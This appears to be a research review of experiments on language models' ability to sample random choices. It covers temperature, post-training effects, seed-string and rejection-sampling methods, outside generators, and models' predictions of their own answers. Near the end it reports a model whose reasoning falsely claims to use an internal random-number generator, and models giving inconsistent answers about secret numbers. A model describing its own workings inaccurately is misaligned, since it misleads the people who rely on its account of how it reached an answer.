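In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could recognise a distribution from data. They used Python to simulate 100 flips of each of 11 coins, whose chance of a 1 ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. For each of the 121 pairings of a set of flips with a probability, they showed Llama 3.1 70B the flips and asked whether they came from a coin with that probability. The model was good at rejecting probabilities that did not match the flips.

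Next, Xiao and colleagues had the model make up 100 flips for each coin and judge them in the same way. This time it often matched the flips to the wrong coin, except when the chance of a 1 was 0% or 100%. It tended to choose coins with a higher chance of a 1, which suggests it had produced too many ones. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, because it gave only the probability of a 1. Stating both probabilities cut the model's average error across all coins from about 0.25 to 0.12.

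The recognition test may require little more than counting ones. Llama made some mistakes on the Python flips too. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it rejected the right coin when the count was slightly off, such as 48 ones from a fair coin. But in 100 flips of a fair coin, the number of ones differs from 50 by at least two about three quarters of the time. A model that rejects a fair coin for this reason is comparing proportions without allowing for chance.

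Models don't always describe a distribution more accurately than they sample from it. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model. For five of six common kinds of distribution, it correctly named the type and parameters at least 90% of the time. When it had to write out the probabilities, mostly for less common kinds, it was as inaccurate as when it sampled, with a median distance of 0.71. Naming a distribution is evidently easier than working out its probabilities. GPT-4o, which had strong results, is a much larger model and was tested on simpler targets.

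### Why temperature cannot close the gap

GPT-4o's 70/30 choice would have needed a temperature of about 17. In general, the temperature that gives two options a chosen ratio is

T = (z_A − z_B) / ln(p_A / p_B)

where z_A and z_B are their logits, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities wanted.

Other requests need very different temperatures. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 50/30/20 split, the top two logits were 3.75 apart, which requires a temperature of about 7. A five-way choice with 40% and 30% for the top two options had a gap of more than 16, which requires a temperature of at least 56. For an even choice between 1 and 5, the gap was 9.21, and no finite temperature makes two options with different logits equally likely. A user would have to know the gap in advance and change the temperature for every request. With three or more options, even that may not be enough, because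 temperature divides all the gaps by the same number.

Very high temperatures also raise the probability of tokens that make no sense as answers. Suppose there are 100,000 of these, each with a logit 30 below the top token's. At temperature 1, their combined probability is about a hundred-millionth of the top token's. At temperature 17, it is about 17,000 times the top token's, so the output would be almost pure nonsense. This is probably why answers began to break down when Gu and colleagues raised the temperature to 10.

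Sometimes the model also ranks the options in the wrong order. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 1.5B to flip a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Changing the temperature never changes the ranking, so no setting could bring heads below 50%. Across 100 targets, even using the right answer to choose the best temperature for each one removed only 19% of the error.

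### What post-training does

The error therefore comes from the probabilities, which the model learns in training. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, using the same five targets. After post-training, the mean distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

The base models sampled poorly. All three had errors of at least 0.30 on both uneven choices from 1 to 5. Average error still rose after post-training in all three families, and a second run gave the same result. However, Llama's error on the 70/30 choice fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

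The base and post-trained versions got different prompts, which could explain part of the difference. In the run that used the same prompt for both, Jang and colleagues changed only the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its post-trained version to get the update, then added different amounts of the update to the base model. Adding 0% gives the base model, 100% gives the released post-trained model, and 125% goes beyond it. They did this for Qwen2.5 and for the first post-training stage of OLMo-2, whose developers published every stage of its training.

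| Share of the update added | OLMo-2: mean distance | Qwen2.5: mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 25% | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| 50% | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 75% | 0.274 | 0.379 |
| 100% | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 125% | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The strongest causal evidence in the study comes from comparing rows that differ only in the model's weights. When both versions get the same prompt, about three quarters of the original difference between base and post-trained Qwen2.5 remains, so the prompt format accounts for roughly a quarter. The probability of Qwen2.5's top answer also rose from 59% with no weight update to 85% with the full update and 95% with the update scaled to 125%.

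The experiment can't show which part of the update matters. It also doesn't test whether an unrelated change of the same size would damage sampling too. A coding version of Qwen2.5 provides partial evidence on this. Its developers continued training the base model on trillions of tokens without teaching it to follow instructions, and its mean distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. So more training doesn't necessarily make sampling worse, although this is only one model.

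Jang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2 through its three post-training stages. The mean distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after the model learned to imitate example answers, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures show when the distance grew but not how much each method would increase it on its own.

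Gu and colleagues found a similar contrast in the logits. They asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning off, and read the probabilities of the first token. The post-trained Qwen3-8B put 97% of the probability on two digits, and the post-trained OLMo3-7B put 69% on the digit 3. The base versions gave each digit between 5% and 14%. The distance from uniform rose after post-training from about 0.12 to 0.77 for Qwen3 and from about 0.11 to 0.65 for OLMo3. This comparison has no sampling noise, but it covers only two pairs of models and one type of request.

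West and Potts (2025) found the same pattern in larger models. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, they compared Llama 3.1 base models of 8 and 70 billion parameters with versions from four kinds of post-training. When asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the base models of both sizes gave answers much closer to uniform than the post-trained versions did. Among the post-trained versions, the one trained only to imitate example answers came closest. The 70-billion-parameter models were further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter ones, even without post-training.

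West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against an opponent that knew their probabilities and always searched the most likely place. A perfectly random player would win about 86% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5%, and Meta's post-trained version won 31%.

The reason post-training has this effect is less certain. Jang and colleagues point to rewards that score one answer at a time. If a model gives answer *i* with probability p_i and that answer gets a score r_i, the model's average score is Σ p_i r_i. This average is highest when the model always gives the answer with the best score, so if 42 scores even slightly higher than 57, training pushes the model towards 42. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2 had already become worse after the imitation stage, which doesn't use such rewards. Mistral's model also got worse, and public descriptions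 of its post-training mention only imitation.

All of these comparisons use models whose base versions are public. Outsiders can't repeat them on the strongest commercial models, so the claim that post-training also causes the problem in those models is a reasonable extrapolation.

### What pretraining text contributes

Some of the bias exists before post-training. West and Potts found that 7 was also the most common answer from the base models, but by a much smaller margin. Gu and colleagues suggest that models favour numbers such as 7 and 42 because these are common in the training text, but they did not test this.

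The best evidence on numbers in training text concerns digits. In many collections of real-world figures, the first digit is *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), a pattern called Benford's law. A 1 comes first about 30% of the time and a 9 less than 5%. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found a similar skew in the 22-terabyte collection of text used to train OLMo-2. When the researchers gave six models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, the models produced too many small digits. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of digits instead of 10%, and the skew was stronger at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer.

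Shao and colleagues traced the bias to a small set of units in the later layers of the network, and switching those units off reduced it. This shows that the units contribute to the bias, but not that digit frequencies in the training text created the units. Showing that would require comparing a model trained on normal text with one trained on text in which every digit is equally common.

Arithmetic also differs from random choice, and Benford's law, which favours 1, fits models' favourite numbers poorly. Models mostly choose numbers such as 7, 37, 42 and 73. Even the OLMo3 base model, when asked for a random digit, gave 1 a probability of only 5.9%, less than half of what it gave 4. These preferences more plausibly come from text in which people pick "random" numbers, because people also favour 7 and avoid the ends of a range, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

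### Knowing when to randomise

A model could also fail to notice that it should choose randomly. The server-patrol game doesn't test this, because its prompt included an instruction to inspect each server with equal probability. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, Lingyu Yang (2025) separated the decision to randomise from the sampling by supplying the random choices from outside the model.

Yang's game is based on a Chinese story about a horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players choose an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse earns a point, or each earns half a point if they tie. A player who always chooses at random from the remaining horses can expect half of the seven points whatever the opponent does, because each of the opponent's horses is equally likely to meet any of the player's. A player with a predictable order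 can lose six of the seven rounds, because the opponent can play the 1 against the player's 7 and beat every other horse with the next one up.

Before each move, the software privately gave each model a random pick from its remaining horses, which it could use or ignore. Yang measured how often the models' moves matched these picks. Five models played ten games against each opponent, including themselves, under three prompts. One included the story and encouraged clever play, one gave only the rules, and one identified choosing uniformly at random as the equilibrium strategy, meaning neither player could gain by departing from it.

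The two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Doubao 1.5 Pro, largely ignored the random picks under all three prompts. Doubao kept playing its fastest horses early, even after repeated games. The three stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the picks much more when the prompt revealed the strategy and the opponent was also strong. With the story prompt, o4-mini first suggested that random play was best, but later said the answer might be more complicated.

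Against weaker opponents, the stronger models mostly stopped randomising and exploited the opponents' habits. This is good play, so a low rate of randomising doesn't always mean that a model has misunderstood the game. The clearest positive result came from a prompt that gave the model the strategy, which tests whether a model will follow the strategy more than whether it can find it. All five models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better at this part of the task.

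## Ways to get better random choices from a model

In Yang's horse race, the software supplied the random picks and the models only had to use them. Other researchers have tried to get better random choices from the model itself by changing its prompt or retraining it. Any method needs a source of randomness and a calculation that turns it into choices with the requested odds. The calculation in the sampling algorithm that Jang and colleagues wrote out for GPT-4o was sound, but the algorithm failed because GPT-4o had to make up the random number.

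### Writing a random-looking string

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) prompt the model to write a complex, unpredictable string, work out its choice from the whole string and then answer. The randomness still comes from the software that picks each token, and the calculation combines the small random choices from many tokens into one.

The method of calculation is up to the model. For equal odds, DeepSeek-R1 usually added up the characters' standard numeric codes (A is 65 and 7 is 55), divided the sum by the number of options and used the remainder to choose. With three options, the remainder is 0, 1 or 2. For uneven odds, it often gave each character position a different weight before adding.

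Misaki and Akiba proved a limit on the error of the simple sum. Let M be the number of options, and assume it is prime (a longer formula covers other cases). Let d_i be the total variation distance between the remainder of character *i*'s code and a uniform choice among the M options. If the characters are independent, the final choice differs from uniform by at most

(√(M − 1) / 2) × 2d_1 × 2d_2 × … × 2d_n

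Each character with d_i below 1/2 multiplies the limit by a number below 1, so the error shrinks quickly as the string gets longer. Suppose there are two options and each character's code is odd with probability 60%. Then d_i is 0.1 and each character multiplies the limit by 0.2, which gives a limit of 0.1 for one character, 0.02 for two and 0.004 for three. A direct calculation for three characters gives the same error. The sum of the codes is odd if exactly one code is odd or all three are, which has probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.6³ = 0.504, or 0.004 above 1/2.

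Misaki and Akiba tested five models on five choices, with ten runs of 100 calls each. The table gives the average total variation distance for two of the choices. In the nine-way choice, the target probability was 36% for one option and 8% for each of the others.

| Model | 70/30, plain prompt | 70/30, with string | Nine-way, plain prompt | Nine-way, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
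| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| o4-mini | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Software generator | 0.04 | | 0.13 | |

A model that always gave the most likely option would score 0.30 and 0.64, so several of these models were doing nearly that with the plain prompt. With the string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the software generator, which scores above zero only because the samples were small.

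The string also helped a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that looked for patterns in past moves. The model roughly broke even over 100-game matches when it used the string, and scored lower when the prompt only told it to vary its moves.

By Misaki and Akiba's main measure, having the model write a string before choosing reduced the error in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and choice. The exception was QwQ-32B flipping a fair coin, which it already did well without the string. Of the 1,000 strings it wrote for this task, 947 began with 7. In 50 responses it used only the first character to decide, and the 45 of those strings that began with 7 produced 43 tails and 2 heads.

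The method also depends on correct arithmetic. On the nine-way choice, DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 0.45 with 8-character strings to 0.14 with 24 characters, then rose to 0.26 with 128. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to arithmetic mistakes in the longer sums. Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters got worse at flipping a fair coin when they used a string. The prompt must make the model write out the calculation. Otherwise, a reasoning model may invent a result without using the string.

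### When the strings repeat

*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, August 2026) challenges the idea that model-written strings are random enough. The researchers asked six models for 1,000 strings each, all 16 characters long. None of the models used the 95 available characters evenly. Claude Opus 4.6 used only 68 of them, and Kimi K2.5 only 29. When Qwen3.5-27B used the string method to sample from an exponential distribution, its strings repeatedly began with `K7mP9xQ2`.

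The limit on the error already allows for uneven character frequencies, so they are not a serious problem in themselves. Repeated openings are worse, because they add the same amount to every sum. If there are two options and every string starts with the same eight characters, each of those characters has a d_i of 1/2 and multiplies the limit by 1. A 16-character string is then no better than an eight-character one.

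The limit no longer applies if the characters depend on each other. Suppose each code is still odd 60% of the time, but the second and third characters always match the first. The sum is then odd exactly when the first code is odd, so the error stays at 0.1 instead of falling to 0.004. A model that mostly picks from a few stock strings could have this problem even if each position looked varied on its own.

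Misaki and Akiba also proved a limit that allows characters to depend on earlier ones, but it requires every character to keep some minimum probability whatever came before it. That condition barely holds if a model has written `K7mP9xQ` and is almost certain to continue with 2. They checked 5,000 strings from DeepSeek-R1 and found that knowing whether one character's code was odd barely helped predict the codes up to three places later. This is good evidence that dependence is weak in DeepSeek-R1's strings, but it covers only pairs of characters, and other models may repeat themselves more.

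Guo and colleagues' proposed correction, dual-seed comparison, uses two strings:

1. The model writes two 16-character strings and shuffles each one.
2. It compares them position by position, writing 1 where the first string's character has the higher code and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the 16 digits as a binary number and divides by 65,536, which gives a number from 0 up to just under 1.
4. It converts that number to the target distribution. For a 70/30 choice, anything below 0.7 means A.

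If two characters are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the higher code, however skewed the distribution is. Ties count as 0, so the probability of a 1 is (1 − m) / 2, where m is the probability that the two characters match. In the experiments m was about 0.02, so the probability of a 1 was about 49%.

The two strings still have to be independent of each other, but the model writes the second with the first in its context. In three of the five models tested, the two strings had the same character in the same position far less often than they would by chance. The models may have been making the second string look different from the first.

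Guo and colleagues tested the method on five continuous distributions, with five runs of 200 draws for each model, and measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the draws and the target. The two-string method had the smallest gap in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. For uniform decimals from Claude Opus 4.6, the gap was 0.72 when the model answered directly, 0.24 with one string and 0.14 with two. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gaps were 0.33, 0.37 and 0.08. A perfect sampler would average about 0.06 and exceed 0.096 5% of the time. The two-string method averaged below 0.096 in 12 of the 25 combinations.

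The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Guo and colleagues limited both methods to 16-character strings, although DeepSeek-R1 had done better with 24. Their prompt also gave every step of the two-string calculation but left the model to devise its own calculation for the single string. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions.

To find the source of the remaining error, Guo and colleagues used software to do the calculations on Claude's strings. For uniform decimals, the gap was 0.34 without shuffling, 0.14 with shuffling, and 0.055 when Python generated the strings. Python's strings gave the smallest gap for every model in this test, so most of the remaining error came from the models' strings. Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for anything that needs to be secure, because an attacker who knows the prompt may be able to predict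 the strings.

### Accepting or rejecting coin flips

Verbalized rejection sampling, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes some of its randomness from outside the model. Suppose the target is 70% ones and 30% zeros. Software flips a fair coin and puts the result in a prompt, along with descriptions of the target and the coin. The model reasons and then answers T to accept the result or F to reject it. The software keeps flipping and sending new prompts until the model accepts a result.

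In ordinary rejection sampling, the probability of accepting a result x is

A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where P(x) is its target probability, Q(x) is its probability on the coin, and M is the largest value of P(x) / Q(x). Here M is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. The model should therefore accept every one, and it should accept a zero with probability 0.3 / (1.4 × 0.5), or 43%. Out of 100 flips, about 50 ones and 21 zeros survive, which is the required 70/30.

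Accepting a zero 43% of the time is itself a random choice with set odds, which models are bad at. The method still helps because the coin supplies much of the randomness and the model only has to be random about zeros. If the model accepts 53% of zeros instead of 43%, the final share of ones is 65%, so an error of ten percentage points in its decisions becomes an error of less than five in the result. In direct sampling, the result would be off by the full ten points. But the model does have to vary its decisions. If it rejected every zero because rejection was the likelier outcome, it would return only ones, just as GPT-4o returned only the likelier option in Jang and colleagues' 70/30 test.

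Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target shares of ones, from 0% to 100%, with four wordings for each. Llama 3.1 70B's average distance from the target fell from 0.20 with direct sampling to 0.06. Even a perfect sampler would average about 0.03, because each target had only 100 draws. The error also fell for GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, in most cases by more than half.

To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the coin, Xiao and colleagues kept the prompt but always proposed a 1, with targets whose correct acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Llama's average error was 0.12, so the prompt helped even without outside randomness. The improvement didn't come from correct mathematics, since Llama usually left M out of its calculation. When the researchers told it to include M, the error rose to 0.18 without the coin and from 0.06 to 0.07 with it.

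The method is more interesting as an experiment than as a practical tool, because it needs up to two prompts per accepted draw on average, and software that can simulate a fair coin can just as easily simulate a 70/30 one.

### Supplying a random number or a seed

Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 directly in the prompt. In one example, they gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. The model divided the interval into seven equal parts, calculated that 0.639 × 7 is about 4.5, and chose the fifth colour, purple. To sample from a bell curve, the model has to estimate the value below which 63.9% of the curve lies, which is harder without a calculator.

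Supplying random numbers worked well even for models that had failed badly without help. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for digits from 0 to 9, and those with at least 8 billion passed the test for a bell curve. All four sizes from 4 to 32 billion had the same p-value for digits, 0.23, most likely because they all converted every number correctly. The p-value would then depend only on the numbers supplied. Gemini 3.0 Pro also handled a mixture of two bell curves. As with GPT-4o's sampling algorithm, the models had lacked only the random number.

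Gu and colleagues also tested whether models could carry out the steps of a pseudorandom number generator in their reasoning text. This kind of generator is a formula that repeatedly turns one number, its state, into the next. A simple one might multiply the state by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after dividing by 16, so that 7 leads to 6, then 1, then 8. The starting state is called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence.

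The researchers gave each model the code for a pseudorandom number generator and a seed, with no way to run the code. Qwen3-8B computed the correct digit 97.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, and Qwen3-1.7B 21.3%. Models struggled with the generator for a bell curve, which needs two random numbers in a row, because by the second number the state was so large that they multiplied incorrectly.

Working through the code for every choice takes far too much text for an agent that needs random numbers often. The model also has to carry the state from one choice to the next, which a fresh instance cannot do. Calls that start from the same seed all give the same answer. Gu and colleagues avoided this by supplying a different seed each time. When the models chose their own seeds, they favoured certain ones, which made the results biased again.

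### Training models to sample

Training changes the model's probabilities, so it can answer directly, without a string or a long calculation. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of training on requests for one random number from a named distribution, using 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters.

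One method teaches the model the correct probability of every possible next token. Suppose the model should choose a whole number from 1 to 20 with equal probability, and each digit is a token. Eleven of the 20 numbers begin with 1, so the first token should be 1 with probability 55%. After a 1, the model should stop with probability 1/11, because one of those eleven numbers is 1 itself. The other method draws answers from the target distribution and trains the model to imitate them. It is simpler, but each example contains only one draw, so Baldelli and colleagues used about ten times as many training steps. When they gave both methods the same number of steps, the results were statistically indistinguishable.

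The models were trained on 24 kinds of distribution and then tested on 12 others. Their error, measured by how far the samples would have to move to match the target distribution, fell by a median factor of two to four. Some of the new distributions were closely related to the training ones, but one had four separate peaks, and no training distribution had more than one peak inside its range. The improvement also held across four rewordings of the prompt, so it did not depend on one exact wording.

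Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues wrote 102 requests for things like a random name, city, animal or food. Before training, a few first tokens held 90% of the probability. After training, that 90% was spread over ten to a hundred times as many. Most models also did better on NoveltyBench, a benchmark that rewards both variety and quality. Only some models placed the correct answers in multiple-choice questions more evenly after training.

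The training mainly hurt arithmetic reasoning. Some models got worse at school-level word problems, though how much varied. The models still predicted ordinary text about as well as before, so the training had not simply flattened all their probabilities.

Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A single random answer is neither right nor wrong, so they had to score a group of answers. They could not simply give every answer in the group the same score based on how well the group matched the target, because their training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Every answer would end up with a score of zero, and the model would learn nothing.

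They instead gave each answer its own reward, 2(q − f), where q is the answer's target probability and f is the fraction of the other answers in the group that match it. Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 64 answers contains a single B. The B gets 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6, and each A gets about 2 × (0.7 − 0.984) = −0.57, so training makes B more likely and A less likely.

This training cut Qwen2.5 1.5B's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. But on kinds of distribution it had not trained on, its median distance from the target was still 0.38 above a perfect sampler's. That was better than larger models without this training, but far from accurate. The model largely kept its general abilities, whereas training it directly on the target probabilities damaged them in the same study.

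The reward can only encourage answers that the model sometimes gives. If all 64 answers are A, they all get the same reward, and subtracting the average again leaves zero. This could be a serious obstacle for a model like GPT-4o, which almost never gives the less likely option. Both kinds of training also require access to the model's weights, so most users of commercial models cannot use them.

### Using an outside generator

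When the options and their odds are known, the simplest solution is to let ordinary software choose. This is harder when nobody can list the options in advance, as with a request for an original story. Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 100 open-ended requests, eight times each. On average, the eight answers included 4.7 clearly different ones with a plain prompt, 6.2 when the model wrote its own string, 6.0 when a software generator supplied the string, and 5.7 when the model was allowed to call a generator. DeepSeek-R1 often got the generator's name or settings wrong, but newer models probably make such mistakes much less often.

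Random choices can still go wrong when a model writes working code to make them. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python for each draw. The models wrote suitable code, using a standard function for random integers and setting no seed. Python normally picks a fresh seed when none is set, but the answers were the same from run to run, probably because the system running the code reset the seed to the same value each time. A user could not have spotted the problem by reading the code. A model can also cause it by including a line such as `random.seed(42)`, which programmers often use to make results repeatable.

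The answers improved when Gu and colleagues told the models to set a different seed on each run, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro followed the instruction and sampled correctly, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the line that set the seed. Calls made at almost the same moment could still return certain numbers too often. A seed based on the clock is also insecure, because an attacker could guess roughly when the code ran and try each possible time. Gu and colleagues suggest giving models a sampling tool that keeps its own state between calls, so the model never has to choose or remember a seed.

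## How well models predict their own choices

When a model calls a good sampling tool, neither the model nor anyone else can predict the result. Without a tool, a model usually gives the answers it favours, so someone with a tally of its past answers can predict them fairly well. It is harder to establish whether the model can predict them too, because it has to predict in one conversation what it would answer in another.

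### What there is to predict

A model can try to predict its most common answer, how often it gives each answer, or its answer in one particular run. It could get the first two exactly right. For GPT-4o, asked for a number from 1 to 100, that would include predicting 42 as its most common answer, given in about 78% of runs.

Because the random pick happens outside the network, even perfect self-knowledge cannot guarantee a correct forecast of a single run. Suppose the model answers *i* with probability p_i and the forecaster names *i* with probability q_i. The forecast is then right with probability

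Σ q_i p_i ≤ max p_i

The sum is a weighted average of the p_i, so it cannot exceed the largest p_i. A forecaster therefore does best by always predicting the model's most likely choice, which is right 78% of the time for GPT-4o.

A forecaster might instead imagine the request and answer it as usual. That answer is another draw from the same distribution, so q_i equals p_i and the chance of being right drops to the match probability, about 61%. Generating several answers in one response and predicting the most common one might not help much, since models tend to avoid repeating themselves within a response.

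The ceiling on self-prediction accuracy varies widely between models. In tests by Jang and colleagues, it was 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always answered 47, but only 11% for GPT-5.4. A raw self-prediction score is hard to interpret without knowing this ceiling. At temperature 0, the ceiling is close to 100% for every model.

Forecasting one's own percentages is also different from describing a target distribution. GPT-4o could state the odds of a 70/30 choice but always returned A, so the correct forecast of its own behaviour would have been 100% A. A model that repeated the requested odds would be off by 0.3 in total variation distance, so being able to describe a distribution could make a model's forecast worse.

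A correct forecast does not prove self-knowledge, because many models share the same favourite numbers. For the range 1 to 5, Ansari found that the top answer was 3 in 30 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format, and 7 was nearly as dominant for 1 to 10. Anyone who knows this can probably name the favourite of a model they have never used. The range 1 to 100 makes a better test because favourites differ more. There, 42 was the top answer most often, but 73 led in six combinations, 47 in two and 37 in one.

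### Secret numbers and Hangman

A model told to think of a number and keep it secret may have no choice to report later. *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It* illustrates this with a 2025 thought experiment about rock-paper-scissors. A user tells a chatbot to choose silently, the chatbot replies that it has chosen, and the user asks what it chose. The chatbot has a choice to report if the probabilities at that point are all on one option. If they are spread over all three, it chooses only when the user asks.

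When a chatbot says it has made a random choice without revealing it, it cannot remember that choice as a person would. It computes its next reply from the conversation so far, which contains only the claim that it has chosen. The network reuses intermediate results from its earlier calculations, but the text fully determines them. They can therefore encode a fixed preference, but not a random pick that never appeared in the text.

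Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this into a proof. In Hangman, one player thinks of a word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the model has chosen the word, the guesser has found that its four letters include A in second place and E in fourth, and CAKE and GAME both still fit. The guesser now tries K. The model has to fill in the K if the word is CAKE and say there isn't one if it is GAME. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so if the model sees only the conversation, the probability that it gives a particular reply is the same whichever word it is. It therefore can't be certain to answer correctly in both cases, even if it answers at random.

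The argument assumes that the secret word could have been either one. A model that always chose CAKE after that opening would never contradict itself, but anyone could discover its secret by running the same conversation and asking.

To test real models, the researchers had a scripted player make four turns of guesses and then split the game into branches. In one branch, the player asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the clues, and one was the revealed word. A model passed if it answered yes to the revealed word and no to the other four. A model that answered by coin flip would pass about 3% of the time. The table gives the pass rate over 50 games.

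| Model | Sees only the conversation | Keeps all its reasoning text | Keeps short private notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

With access only to the conversation, the models did little better than coin flips. GPT-OSS 20B typically denied every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several. Four existing memory systems, which store and look up facts from the conversation, scored between 0% and 14% because the word never appeared in the conversation. Private notes almost completely solved the problem for three of the four models.

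A written record was not always enough. In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. Keeping the reasoning text raised GPT-OSS 20B's success rate from 2% to 66%, but Qwen3 32B's rose only from 12% to 16%. Qwen3 32B tended to reveal the illness during the conversation, which counted as a failure.

Many chat services delete a model's reasoning between turns, so their users can run into this problem. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues documented it in the ordinary chat versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the reasoning stays in the context, a model that reports its secret number is reading it rather than predicting it.

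Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested secret numbers directly. Each conversation told the model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, included a reply confirming that it had done so, and then asked about one number, such as "is it 7?" They ran 200 conversations for each of the ten numbers. If every conversation had a definite secret number, and the model answered truthfully, then

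Σ P(yes to *i*) = Σ P(the number is *i*) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, which means they answered "no" for nearly every number. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models were judging how likely a guess is to be right. A guess at one number out of ten is probably wrong, so "no" is the safer answer.

One version of GPT-4o had a near-perfect total of 1.085 for numbers from 1 to 10, but this was evidently a coincidence. Its total was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3, 1.6 for 1 to 5 and 0.08 for 1 to 20.

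Even a fixed preference may not last through a conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models ten numbers between 0 and 99, told them to pick one secretly, and had another model ask yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had picked, so the answer never entered the real game. Depending on the model, the pick changed at least once in 94% to 100% of games. GPT-4o's pick changed in 43% of turns.

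Most of the models picking numbers ran at temperature 0, so random sampling cannot explain why their picks changed. A better explanation is that each new question and answer changed the text the model was reading, which changed the top-scoring number. For Qwen2.5 14B, further training for consistency cut the share of turns on which the pick changed from 37% to 14%, but the pick still changed at least once in 95% of games.

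### Avoiding an earlier answer

Models can also give false accounts of how they choose. Gu and colleagues recorded a model that, when asked for a random digit, wrote in its reasoning that it would call its "internal pseudo-random number generator" and supposed that this had produced a 7. The network contains no such generator. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore tested whether models could use a prediction of their own answers without having to state it.

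In his Second Chance game, a model first answers a set of multiple-choice questions. In a fresh conversation, it sees one of the questions again, with a message saying that its earlier answer was wrong and instructing it to choose a different one. The message may be false, and it doesn't reveal the earlier answer. To follow the instruction, the model has to predict what it would have answered and avoid that option.

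Any change of wording can alter an answer, even at temperature 0. Ackerman therefore ran a control in which the message said that the earlier response had been "lost in transmission" and asked the model to choose again. If c is the share of answers that change in the game and c₀ the share that change in the control, the score is

(c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

A model that changed 40% of its answers in the game and 10% in the control would score 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. Perfect self-prediction would score 100%. Several recent models scored modestly above zero, and newer and larger models generally did better.

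A model might change its answers more often for reasons unrelated to self-prediction. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the game, considers whether the models were guessing at random, deliberately choosing implausible options or making their answers noisier.

On questions they had originally got wrong, nearly all models did better than chance the second time, except for the older Claude 3 models, so random guessing doesn't explain most models' second answers. When the four models whose probabilities were available changed an answer, they picked the option that had originally ranked second between 44% and 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick from the other three options. This suggests that these four weren't choosing implausible options either.

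GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had more concentrated probabilities in the game than at the start, so noise can't explain their success. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 had more spread-out probabilities in the game, so noise could explain some or all of theirs.

Even the GPT results don't show special self-knowledge. A model could do fairly well by assuming that it had chosen the most plausible option and then moving to the next one. Another model with similar knowledge could often do the same.

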